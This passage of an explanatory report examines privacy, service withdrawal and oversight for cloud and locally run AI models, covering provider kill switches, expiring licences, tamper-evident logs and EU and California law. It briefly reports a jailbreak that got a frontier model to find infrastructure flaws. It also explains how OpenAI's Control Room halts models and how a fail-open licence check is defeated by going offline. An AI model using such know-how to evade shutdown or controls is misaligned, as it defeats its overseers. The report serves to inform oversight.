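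When Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, it described how the system prevents Apple's staff from reading users' requests. Before sending a request, the device checks cryptographic proof of which software the server is running. It accepts only software whose fingerprint appears in a public log, and encrypts the request so that only approved servers can decrypt it. Administrators cannot log in to the servers to read requests, and the servers delete the data after answering. Outside researchers can examine the published software for flaws.

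The user still has to trust the hardware and the researchers' ability to find mistakes. Apple has extended the system to Google's data centres, so the system also has to keep the data from Google's staff. If the design works, Apple cannot search past conversations for a scam network, as OpenAI can. Apple can still train its models to refuse dangerous requests, or have the system check requests automatically before deleting them.

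### Local servers open to the internet

A model on its owner's machine may be private from AI companies but still open to strangers. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Owners may open it to other machines so they can use the model from a phone or share it with colleagues. A mistake in the network settings can open it to the whole internet, and Ollama does not require a password by default.

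*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites two counts of exposed Ollama servers. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, listed nearly 20,000. Another research team found 152,137 over 362 days. The second number is a running total, so it may include servers that were online only briefly and may count machines more than once if their address changed. Some entries could also be decoys.

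To learn who looks for these servers, Elzer and colleagues set up four decoys that imitated Ollama but had no model behind them. Over 84 days from June to September 2026, the decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses. Most came from automated programs that checked what was running and which models were available. Some visitors tried to use the supposed model for their own purposes, change its files or take control of the computer. The decoys recorded attempts, so the results do not show how many real owners had a break-in.

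An intruder could use the owner's hardware or reach private data. A cloud provider's security staff might notice strange traffic from thousands of customers, but the owner of one home server may never look at its records. Keeping the server closed to the internet or requiring a login removes most of this risk, and a fully offline machine does not have it.

### Records kept by an employer or device owner

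Turning off the network stops a provider from watching in real time, but other people may still have access to the machine. Many chat programs save conversations as ordinary files. An employer that manages a laptop can install software that records the screen or copies those files. If a department shares one local model on an office server, the administrator can log every prompt, and some organisations have a legal reason to do so.

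Suppose an employee asks a local model on a work laptop about a medical condition. No AI company receives the question, but the chat program may save it, and the company's nightly backup may copy it to a server that the IT department can search. If the employee had used a personal cloud account on their own phone, the provider would have received the question but the employer probably would not. A person worried mainly about their manager might therefore have more privacy with the cloud assistant.

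Family members who share a computer can have the same problem, and so can anyone whose device the police seize. Disk encryption helps against a thief, but not against an administrator who can unlock the machine. Monitoring software can also record activity while a laptop is offline and send the records when it reconnects. Before typing anything sensitive, users should check whether the program saves its history, whether backups include it and who else can log in.

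### Safety and confidentiality

The main argument for monitoring is that a provider can find patterns across users that no individual could. A scam victim sees only the messages they receive, while the provider may see the same script in hundreds of accounts. The provider can also warn other companies, as WhatsApp warned OpenAI, and notice when a model starts giving harmful answers. The publisher of an open-weight model learns of such a fault only if users report it or researchers find it.

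Monitoring also carries risks for people who have done nothing wrong. A false alarm may lead reviewers to read their conversations, and the provider's records may later end up in court. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) warns that conversations with a chatbot can feel private without having legal protection. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' data, 620 for other user data and 28 emergency requests. These requests are very few relative to ChatGPT's user base, but a journalist protecting a source still has reason to worry about them.

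APPSO warns that people who expect surveillance will censor themselves, so someone with violent thoughts might avoid a conversation that could have led them to get help. It also notes that US law lets a company disclose users' data in an emergency but sets no specific safety standards for that decision. Providers therefore largely choose their own threshold for reporting someone, and OpenAI has already changed its threshold.

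Some work, such as the survey research that Nixon and colleagues studied, cannot be done without confidentiality, however careful a provider's reviewers are. People under a repressive government have a stronger reason to avoid leaving records with a company that officials might pressure or hackers might break into.

How much safety is lost when people move to local models depends on who moves. The Florida analyst typed his threats into an ordinary consumer app, and someone acting on impulse probably would not set up a local model first. Organised groups can do so more easily, and the Chinese operation already had. Yet the Russian-speaking spies and many other skilled attackers in Anthropic's report still used Claude despite the risk of detection, probably because it performed better, though convenience may matter too. Nearly all of them used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus rather than Anthropic's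 more powerful Fable and Mythos models. If open-weight models continue to trail the best closed ones by only a few months, attackers will have less reason to risk detection, and providers will probably see a smaller share of serious misuse.

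## How a provider withdraws service, and why it cannot recall a local copy

Banning an attacker's account works because every request to a cloud assistant must pass through the provider's servers. A provider can cut off any other customer the same way, including those who have broken no rules. It may stop serving companies from their country, obey a government order, have a contract dispute with them or run out of money. The table shows what usually happens, though contracts and local laws vary.

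| Why access ends | Who decides | How fast | Notice and appeal | The user's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended account or key | The provider | From the next request | Often no warning; the provider hears any appeal | The provider may keep it after the user can no longer open it |
| Regional or ownership rule | The provider | When the new terms take effect | A public announcement; an appeal only if the provider offers one | Depends on the terms |
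| Government order | A government | Within hours | Users may get none; the provider can negotiate or go to court | Usually stays in the account |
| Dispute with a customer | Either side | At once, or over several months | Whatever the contract provides, then the courts | The customer may have to move it |
| Insolvency | The company's managers, often with a court | Days to months | Users can object if a court supervises the sale | The company deletes it or passes it to a buyer |

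To suspend an account, a provider only has to mark the account or its API key as invalid, because the servers check it at the start of each request. A person who chats with an assistant then loses one service, while a company that uses a single key for all its programs loses access in all of them, even if only one broke the rules. Even a successful appeal won't help with work due that afternoon unless the provider restores access while it considers the case.

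### Anthropic's ownership rule

A company can also lose access because of who owns it. Anthropic's terms already barred use from certain regions, including China, but companies from those regions were reaching Claude through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), published on September 4, extended the ban to organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of such a region, wherever they operate, including any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. The new terms took effect the next day, according to Notebookcheck.

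A software company in Singapore would therefore lose Claude if a Chinese company owned 60% of it, even if all its staff and customers were in Singapore. A joint venture with exactly 50% Chinese ownership would fall short of the threshold, but the rule could still cover it if the Chinese partner had control. The Decoder named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the groups the rule could affect.

Anthropic argued that governments can force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that the companies could use Claude's answers to train competing models. Its announcement does not cover appeals, the data of customers who lose access, or how Anthropic will find out who owns a customer. Ownership can be hard to trace when shares pass through several holding companies.

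### The export order of June 2026

Governments can make a provider act even faster. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, 2026. The letter ordered the company to suspend access to two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

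According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality. It therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Customers who used the models through Amazon also lost access, because Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke it for "all users in all regions" (LBC, 2026). Anthropic's other models kept working.

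According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the department had received a report of a way to bypass the models' safeguards and get the models to find security flaws in critical infrastructure. But Anthropic said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), that the letter contained no specific details of the concern. The company said the order was probably a misunderstanding. Rozenshtein wrote three days later that the government plausibly had the legal authority but that the facts were unclear.

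The government later let a small group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to customers the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Customers had been without it for more than 18 days, or over 430 hours. By comparison, ChatGPT lost less than 8 hours to faults in the 90 days to September 4, according to OpenAI's figures. Most Fable users could switch to another Claude model the same evening, but anyone who had tested their work only on Fable 5 had to start again or wait.

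Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT affected one country, but the American order led the provider to withdraw two models worldwide because it could not separate the users the order covered from everyone else.

### Disputes over how a customer uses the service

Microsoft's withdrawal of services from an Israeli military unit in 2025 was slower and much narrower. On August 6, *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using Azure to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms forbid that use. The company announced a review on August 15. On September 25, its president told employees that it had disabled specified cloud storage and AI services for the unit (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

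Smith says that Microsoft never opened the customer's files. Investigators examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and found evidence that supported parts of the report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith says *The Guardian*'s outside sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. A provider that keeps such commitments can still withdraw a service, but it may need someone else to discover the misuse. Smith doesn't mention an appeal or what would happen to the stored files.

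The digital rights group EFF welcomed the decision. It had also raised human rights concerns with Google and Amazon, but neither had given a substantive reply.

In another dispute, the customer removed the provider. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after they disagreed over two contract safeguards on military use of Claude, which Anthropic wanted to keep. The department gave itself six months to remove Claude from its classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Replacing the model takes minutes, but retraining people who have learned to rely on it takes much longer. Anthropic had offered to help the department switch providers without disrupting military operations.

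### Devices that outlived their servers

When a provider closes, its customers' devices can stop working even if the hardware is intact. Humane sold the AI Pin, a $699 wearable device that answered spoken questions. In February 2025 it agreed to sell assets to the computer company HP and gave owners ten days' notice, according to Engadget's *All of Humane's AI pins will stop working in 10 days*. Calls, messages and AI answers stopped working at noon Pacific time on February 28.

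When owners asked whether any offline features would survive, Humane's only example was "battery level" (Gruber, 2025). The company offered refunds only for pins shipped on or after November 15, 2024. The first buyers had received theirs that April, so they got about ten months of use and no refund. Fortune (2025) reported that Humane also planned to erase all remaining customer data when it switched off the servers, so owners had to download anything they wanted to keep before then.

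US law is unclear on how long a company must support a connected device, according to Consumer Reports' *Should Humane’s Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?*. It is also unclear whether a company that buys another's assets takes on duties to the seller's customers.

Owners of Moxie, a robot that talked with children, had even less certainty. Its maker, Embodied, ran out of money in late 2024 after an investor pulled out. Embodied told parents in its *Closing FAQs* that the robot would probably stop working within days, that it could not offer refunds, and that its terms allowed it to end the service without notice. It promised to delete personal data when it dissolved, but if someone bought the company, the buyer would get the data and decide how to use it.

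Embodied initially ruled out running its Moxie robot without the company's cloud, but it later found a way. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release*, a letter to owners, describes OpenMoxie, a program that owners run at home in place of the company's servers. To use it, they first had to install a final update on the robot, which could take an hour, before the servers closed by January 30, 2025. Embodied had no staff left to help and directed people to a group on Reddit.

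A robot that was switched off during those weeks would have missed the update. A provider that wants its devices to work without its servers therefore has to prepare the software while it still has money, and release it while it can still reach the devices. OpenMoxie replaced only Embodied's servers, so it did not guarantee that the robot would work without the internet.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

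A service can continue after its provider becomes insolvent. Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises the sale of its assets. Users could still chat, but a buyer might get their conversations.

Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), dated November 5, set a November 18 deadline for objections to the sale. Objectors had to file a written objection with the clerk in Wilmington under the court's rules and send it to lawyers for several parties. Few ordinary users could have done that in 13 days.

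State officials raised many of the objections instead. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that thirty-nine states and Washington, D.C., set nine conditions for handling user data, and that the company's 48-page draft contract included none of them. The states, D.C., and the federal official who oversees bankruptcy cases also asked for an independent privacy ombudsman. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

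By late November, 42 attorneys general were trying to block Character.AI's sale. They counted more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. The company had kept secret who backed one bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which was one day old when the company chose it to open the auction. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that the judge made Character.AI name the backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors.

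Character.ai announced on December 2 that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for its platform with a bid of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Existing users' data will move to the buyer so that they can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The buyer will not receive the accounts of under-18s or the associated data. This exclusion presumably covers only children whose age the company knows, so the data of a child who claimed to be an adult may still be transferred. The court is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete it around December 31.

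*Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) argues that the court should pause the sale of both data and models until it knows how the company built the models. If the company built them from conversations it had no right to use, removing children's chat histories would not fully solve the problem. But a long delay could end the service, because a bankrupt company still has to pay for its servers.

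### What remains after a download

A provider can stop a model in seconds when it runs on the provider's own machines. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The system is one of the precautions that OpenAI published in November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

The Chinese news report *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026) explains how the system works. When monitoring software detects a problem, it sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests inference, the engine checks whether the job still has permission and, if not, rejects the request. This can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the engine briefly stores recent permissions. If Control Room itself fails, the engine rejects every request, a "fail-closed" design.

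Control Room covers OpenAI's own research jobs, and OpenAI has separate ways to take its public services offline. None of these can stop a copy of gpt-oss-20b on somebody's laptop, because the inference engine there does not need authorization from OpenAI to run the model.

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, one of the provider's three main options is to remove the official download. This stops newcomers from getting the file there, but other people may have uploaded copies, compressed versions or retrained versions elsewhere, and a single surviving copy is enough to restart distribution.

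The provider can also change the licence, though this may affect only later downloads. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that gives perpetual, irrevocable permission to use and copy the material. Meta's licences for its Llama models are stricter, because Meta can end the licence of a user who breaks the terms. That user is then legally required to delete the model, but the file keeps working if they don't.

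Finally, the provider can sue. This may work against a company that sells a product built on the model, since the provider can find it and it has money to lose. A lawsuit is less useful against an anonymous group that runs the model offline, because the provider may never learn that the group has a copy.

Closed weights can also pass beyond the provider's control when they run on a customer's closed network. In April 2026, Anthropic told a US appeals court that it had no visibility into Claude and no "kill switch" for it once the Pentagon had deployed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had a reason to stress its lack of control, because it was trying to disprove the claim that it posed a risk to the military's supply chain (Newsday, 2026). Still, its account is consistent with how a closed network works. Anthropic could refuse to supply a newer version, but the installed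 one would keep running.

If the June order had concerned an open-weight model, its publisher could have taken down the official download within 90 minutes, but the model would have kept working as before for an engineer in Berlin who already had the file.

### Licences that expire

A provider can keep some control over a local copy by making it expire. The software receives a signed licence with an end date and checks the date each time it starts. While the machine is online, the software regularly fetches a new licence. To withdraw the model, the provider stops issuing licences and waits for the old ones to run out.

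The length of the licence determines both how long a user can stay offline and how long the provider must wait for copies to stop working. The table applies this to the 87-day shutdown in Iran in 2026, assuming that the software renews its licence every day while it has a connection.

| Licence lasts | Longest wait before a withdrawn copy stops | Days without the model in an 87-day shutdown |
|---|---|---|
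| 1 day | 1 day | 86 |
| 7 days | 7 days | 80 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 57 |
| 90 days | 90 days | 0 |
| No end date | It never stops | 0 |

A licence long enough for people in Iran would be almost useless for withdrawing a local copy in an emergency. Even a 30-day licence, if renewed on the day of the June order, would still have been valid when the order ended.

Expiry also brings back some of the outages that local execution avoids. If the software had to contact the provider every time it started, a failure like OpenAI's on July 23 could lock out anyone who tried to open it during the outage. A wrong clock could make a valid licence appear expired. If the provider closed, as Embodied did, every copy would eventually stop working unless the company first released an update that removed the check.

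The software could instead keep working when it cannot reach the licence server, a design called "fail-open". This protects honest users from outages, but it also lets anyone keep using a withdrawn model by disconnecting the computer from the network.

A provider can't enforce a licence's expiry date on ordinary open weights, because a user can load the file into another inference engine that doesn't check the licence. To enforce it, the provider has to encrypt the weights and release the key only to approved software, ideally inside hardware that prevents the owner from copying them. The isolated machines that run Gemini on a customer's premises could in principle support such a system. If anyone extracts the decrypted weights even once, those weights can still be run after the licence expires.

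Remote disabling also works only if the device connects to receive the instruction. Google can send Chrome an update that replaces a faulty Gemini Nano, and an employer can erase a laptop it manages, but a device that stays offline keeps its copy of the model until it connects.

### Whether a provider should be able to cut people off

The case for withdrawal is strongest when a model or a customer is causing serious harm and no slower measure would stop it. Microsoft withdrew AI services from a military unit after finding evidence that the unit was probably breaking Microsoft's rules on surveillance. If the safeguards on Fable 5 had failed as badly as the US government feared, switching off the model would have protected people whom neither Anthropic nor the government could have warned individually.

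Withdrawing service gives more protection when no other model can do the same work. A company that loses Claude under the ownership rule can download an open-weight model only months behind the best closed ones, so withdrawal may delay a capable opponent more than it stops one.

The June order also took the models away from people who were using them for protection. The European Commission had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, which it considered useful for cyberdefence, and had to work out what the order meant for Europeans. A critic quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) called export control "very poorly suited" to the government's aim, because it cut off allies just when they were supposed to use the model for defence. Any state that relies on a foreign cloud assistant risks losing access in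 the same way, even if the other government is friendly today.

Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every provider would halt nearly all new releases. It had an obvious commercial interest in that argument, but its customers did lose a product because of a fault that most of them had nothing to do with, and they had no part in the talks that restored it.

Much of this damage comes from how a provider or government withdraws a service. Microsoft disabled particular services for one unit and left others running. Anthropic could have complied without cutting off Americans if it had been able to verify nationality, but it would have had to collect identity documents from millions of people. An emergency may justify giving only 90 minutes' notice, but a planned closure seldom does. Humane's customers would have lost less if the company had given them several months to move their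 data and refunded the device.

Baker McKenzie advises organisations to plan for a model becoming unavailable. A hospital or ministry could do this by keeping a local model that staff have already tested on their most important tasks. The local model might give weaker answers, but no foreign government could switch it off. Its publisher would also be unable to switch off a copy that scammers were running.

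## What oversight remains without the provider

When a model runs offline, its provider can neither see how people use it nor switch it off. Some controls still work because the developer builds them in before release or because people near the machine operate them. Most of the oversight work and many of the legal duties fall to the deployer.

### Controls that need no connection

| Control | Who operates it | What it can catch | Where it fails |
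|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The developer, then the deployer | Faults that appear on the test questions | Faults that appear only with other documents, settings or uses |
| Safeguards trained into the weights | The developer | Many plainly harmful requests | Deliberate alteration, and honest mistakes in ordinary answers |
| Limits on tools | The deployer's IT staff | Actions the assistant has no permission to take | Wrong answers that a person acts on |
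| Local log | The deployer | Which version and documents led to a bad answer | Nobody reads it, or someone alters it |
| Human review | Staff who know the subject | Mistakes an expert can recognise | Reviewers who are rushed or too trusting |
| Periodic inspection | An auditor or a public authority | Untested versions, missing records, new uses | Problems that come and go between visits |

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, it tested how dangerous someone could make them by modifying them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its threshold for high risk. The result helped OpenAI decide whether to release the models. But a developer cannot test every compressed copy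 with every set of documents, so deployers need to test the copy and documents they use.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and this training still works offline. But anyone who has the weights can alter these safeguards, so they are more useful against a careless employee who cannot replace the model file than against a determined owner.

Limits on tools are harder for a user to get around, because separate software enforces them. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) distinguish permission to read data from permission to use a tool or take an action. A hospital could let an assistant read a patient's record and draft a prescription but not send it. The software would block the model if it tried to send the prescription, but this would not protect a patient whose doctor copied a wrong dose from the draft.

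Nobody can check every answer an AI assistant gives in a busy hospital. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, recommend having software screen answers frequently and people review the ones it flags. The screening software may be a language model, but small models that run offline are weak judges. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) used four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, running on a laptop, to check 49 pairs of prompts and responses against yes-or-no questions about topics such as data protection and accessibility. Each model agreed with the reference annotations between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time. Guessing would score about 50% if "yes" and "no" were equally common. Changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points.

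These were legal checks, and a model might do better or worse at spotting medical errors. Still, a hospital should not rely on such a judge alone to decide which answers people see. Also reviewing a random sample would give staff a chance to find mistakes the judge misses.

A single deployer also has far fewer reports to learn from than a cloud provider. Kellogg and colleagues suggest combining reports from tasks that use the same ability, such as summarising. Suppose a hospital uses one model for three kinds of summary and normally gets one complaint a month about each. Three or more complaints about one kind would occur by chance in about 8% of months, so staff might ignore them. Nine or more across all three would occur by chance in only about 0.4% of months. In a hypothetical example from Kellogg and colleagues, a hospital combines its reports, finds that the model leaves out information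 when records are too long, and fixes this by shortening the input.

Inspections have a different weakness, which is that a system that passes one may not remain compliant. Dussert calls the assumption that it will a "compliance fiction". An offline model's weights may stay the same for years while staff add documents or start using it for a new task. An inspector can find a changed file by comparing its fingerprint with the one from the last test, but would have to read the log and talk to staff to find a new use.

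### What a local record should contain

A good record lets someone reconstruct an answer months later. For each request, it should include:

- the time and the account that made the request;
- the fingerprint of the model file, the version of the inference engine, and the instructions and settings;
- the version of the document store and whether its signature was valid;
- the question, the passages the software retrieved with their similarity scores, and the answer;
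- the reason the system answered or declined, including the result of each check;
- whether the user accepted, corrected or rejected the answer.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis recorded much of this on their Raspberry Pi. Their system logged the checks on document updates, the similarity scores, the answers and the scores from the support check. They could work out the other decisions from those records. They point out that such a log does not capture knowledge stored in the model's weights. If the model ignores the retrieved passages and answers from memory, the log can show that the passages do not support the answer, but not where the answer came from.

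The log may also contain patients' names and symptoms. Keeping it on the premises does not by itself satisfy data protection law, so the deployer still has to decide what it needs to record, who may read the log and when to delete it.

An administrator who made a mistake might be tempted to change the log afterwards. Software can make changes visible by linking the entries:

fingerprintₙ = H(entryₙ, fingerprintₙ₋₁)

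H calculates a hash, the same kind of fingerprint that protects the files in a knowledge pack. Each entry's fingerprint depends on the previous entry's. If someone edits entry 200, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one.

An administrator with full control of the machine could alter an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint, so someone else has to keep a copy of the latest one. For example, a records officer could print it every Friday, sign it and lock it away. The administrator could then change only the entries made since the last printout without being caught. Sending each entry through a data diode to a second computer, run by another department, would protect even recent entries unless the two administrators worked together.

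No such method can prove that an entry was accurate when the software wrote it. Someone could also run the same model in another program that keeps no log.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places most of its detailed duties on *high-risk* systems. It defines them mainly by their purpose, so running a system offline does not take it out of this category. Annex III lists purposes such as recruitment and emergency patient triage. AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, can also be high-risk.

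An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the main high-risk rules. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text, the rules apply from December 2, 2027 to systems under Annex III and from August 2, 2028 to those under Annex I. A system already in use before the date that applies to it comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An offline system that nobody modifies could therefore stay outside them for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

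In the Act, "provider" is a legal role, and it can pass to an organisation that has never trained a model. The definitions in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* include anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name, even for their own use. Under the rules reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a deployer also becomes the legal provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The original provider must then share documentation, disclose known faults and give technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

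| Matter | Legal provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Assess the system against the Act and document it | Follow the provider's instructions; many public bodies must also assess effects on people's rights |
| Records | Build in automatic logging; keep any logs it controls | Keep any logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign people with the skill, training and authority to do so |
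| Suspected danger | Correct the system and inform those affected | Stop using it and tell the provider and the authority |
| Serious incident | Report it, investigate and correct the cause | Tell the provider at once, then the distributor and the authority |

Running an assistant locally changes who has to keep its logs. With a cloud assistant, many of the logs are on the provider's servers. On a closed network, the deployer normally controls them all, so the duty to keep logs for six months in the European Commission's *Article 26* covers the whole log. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* notes that the EU AI Act does not specify which data most systems should record, only what the log should make possible, such as identifying a dangerous situation.

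The AI Act, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, says that human overseers must be able to disregard an answer and halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, describes an uneven division of responsibility for this bias between providers and deployers. A provider can warn about the bias, but only the deployer can give staff, such as nurses, enough time to question an answer. The law firm DLA Piper recommends recording every override and looking for patterns, which a deployer can do offline.

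The duty to report covers only serious incidents, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025). These include death, serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Harm can count even if a person made the final decision. In an example from the guidance, cited by the law firm Freshfields, software misreads a medical image and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment.

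The European Commission's *Article 73* sets a general deadline of 15 days to report an incident after the provider or deployer becomes aware of it. The deadline is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of EU law that affects people in several countries. A deployer that cannot reach the provider must report the incident itself, which could easily matter for an offline system still in use after the company that sold it has closed.

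### The open-source exemptions

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) lists four exemptions from these rules for free software. Under the broadest, the Act does not apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, do something the Act prohibits or fall under its transparency rules.

Publishers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have a separate exemption from preparing the usual technical documentation for authorities and for companies that build on the model. Under the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they qualify only if their licence lets people use, change and share the model, and if they publish its weights and information about its design and use. Open weights alone may not be enough, since some licences forbid certain uses. Even exempt publishers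 must have a copyright policy and summarise their training data, according to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*.

This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations falls into this category. Providers of these models must test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering, as Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) sets out. A publisher of open weights can test the model, but it relies on others to tell it about incidents on private machines.

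Retraining a downloaded model can make someone the provider of a new one. BDO's summary of the Commission's guidance puts the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original. A hospital that adapts a large model to its own letters would use far less, but it could still become the legal provider of a high-risk *system* that contains the model, and a free licence would not exempt it. People who use a model only for private purposes do not count as deployers.

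### Shutdown duties in California

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, regulates developers of the largest AI models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The public can report incidents too, which is useful when a local copy is involved because the developer may not know about the incident. SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut a model down.

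An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from training a model that met its thresholds for computing power and cost unless they could promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and any versions derived from it. But the duty covered the model and its derivatives only when they were "controlled by a developer". Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, had narrowed the clause after developers of open models objected that they could not switch off other people's computers. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

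The shutdown clause would therefore have covered a cloud assistant but not a downloaded copy. To limit the risk from downloaded copies, SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down machines that customers used for very large models, which could have stopped a copy on rented servers but not one on a hospital's own computer.

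The EU's stop button works offline because the person overseeing the system uses it on site. It protects patients when a hospital wants to stop a faulty assistant, but it offers no protection against someone who has a dangerous model and wants to keep it running.

### A harmful fault in a hospital

Suppose a public hospital in the EU downloads Gemma 4, adds its own guidelines and builds an assistant that suggests how urgently emergency patients need treatment. The hospital starts using the assistant in 2029 on a closed network. The assistant sometimes gives too low a priority to older patients whose heart attacks cause nausea instead of chest pain.

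Google would receive no data from the hospital, so people there would have to notice the fault. A nurse might override a suggestion, or a doctor might find the heart attack hours later. Either could easily assume the error was an isolated one. Patients might ask questions too, since the hospital must tell them that AI is helping to decide their priority.

Random review could take a long time to reveal the problem. If the fault affects one assessment in 500 and staff review 50 a week, they have about a 10% chance of seeing a case in any given week and a 63% chance within ten weeks. At 2,000 assessments a week, the assistant would make the mistake about 40 times in those ten weeks. Comparing each patient's priority with the final diagnosis would probably reveal the fault sooner, because staff could search for serious illnesses that the assistant had rated as minor.

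The hospital built the system, so it is legally both the provider and the deployer. If a patient died and the assistant may have contributed, the hospital would have to report the death to the national authority within 10 days of learning about it. If the assistant also counts as a medical device, the AI Act requires the hospital to report only breaches of fundamental rights, and the medical-device rules cover harm to patients. These rules may change, because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise both the medical-device rules and the AI Act's list of product laws.

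If the hospital had bought the system instead, it would have to stop using the system and tell the seller immediately, then the authority. The seller would normally make the formal report and investigate. Because the network is closed, someone at the hospital would have to copy out the relevant log entries before the seller could examine them.

Kellogg and colleagues warn that staff can lose skills they no longer practise, which makes a faulty model hard to take out of service. They recommend having staff regularly do important tasks without AI and naming in advance who is responsible for finding the cause of a fault.

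Before repairing anything, the hospital should save the exact model, documents, settings and logs. Under the Act, a provider must inform the authorities of a serious incident before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause. The hospital's staff could then correct the instructions or add a rule that sends certain patients straight to a doctor. If the fault is in the weights, they could retrain the model, wait for Google to publish a better one or choose another.

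Other hospitals with the same file would still have the fault. Google could publish a warning if this hospital reported the fault, but it has no list of everyone who holds a copy. Kellogg and colleagues propose that hospitals share what they learn about common models, which they could do without sharing patients' data.

### Whether to release the most capable weights

When a hospital runs a model offline, its staff, its records and an authority that can inspect it still provide oversight. Some people want developers to withhold the weights of the most capable models mainly because a criminal group could run them without any of these controls.

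The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) acknowledges that open weights help researchers and businesses, especially those with little money. But it warns that developers cannot recall the weights and that misuse outside a monitored service is harder to prevent or trace. A developer that withholds a model can still publish it later. Even a few months' delay can help if defenders use the time to fix security flaws that the new model can find.

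The US government took the opposite position in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. The plan encourages open models because they free start-ups from dependence on one provider and suit organisations that cannot send sensitive data to an outside company. It leaves the decision to release a model to its developer. The export order of June 2026 strengthened the case for open weights abroad by showing how quickly foreign users could lose access to a closed model. Restrictions in one country would also have little effect if developers elsewhere published equally capable weights.

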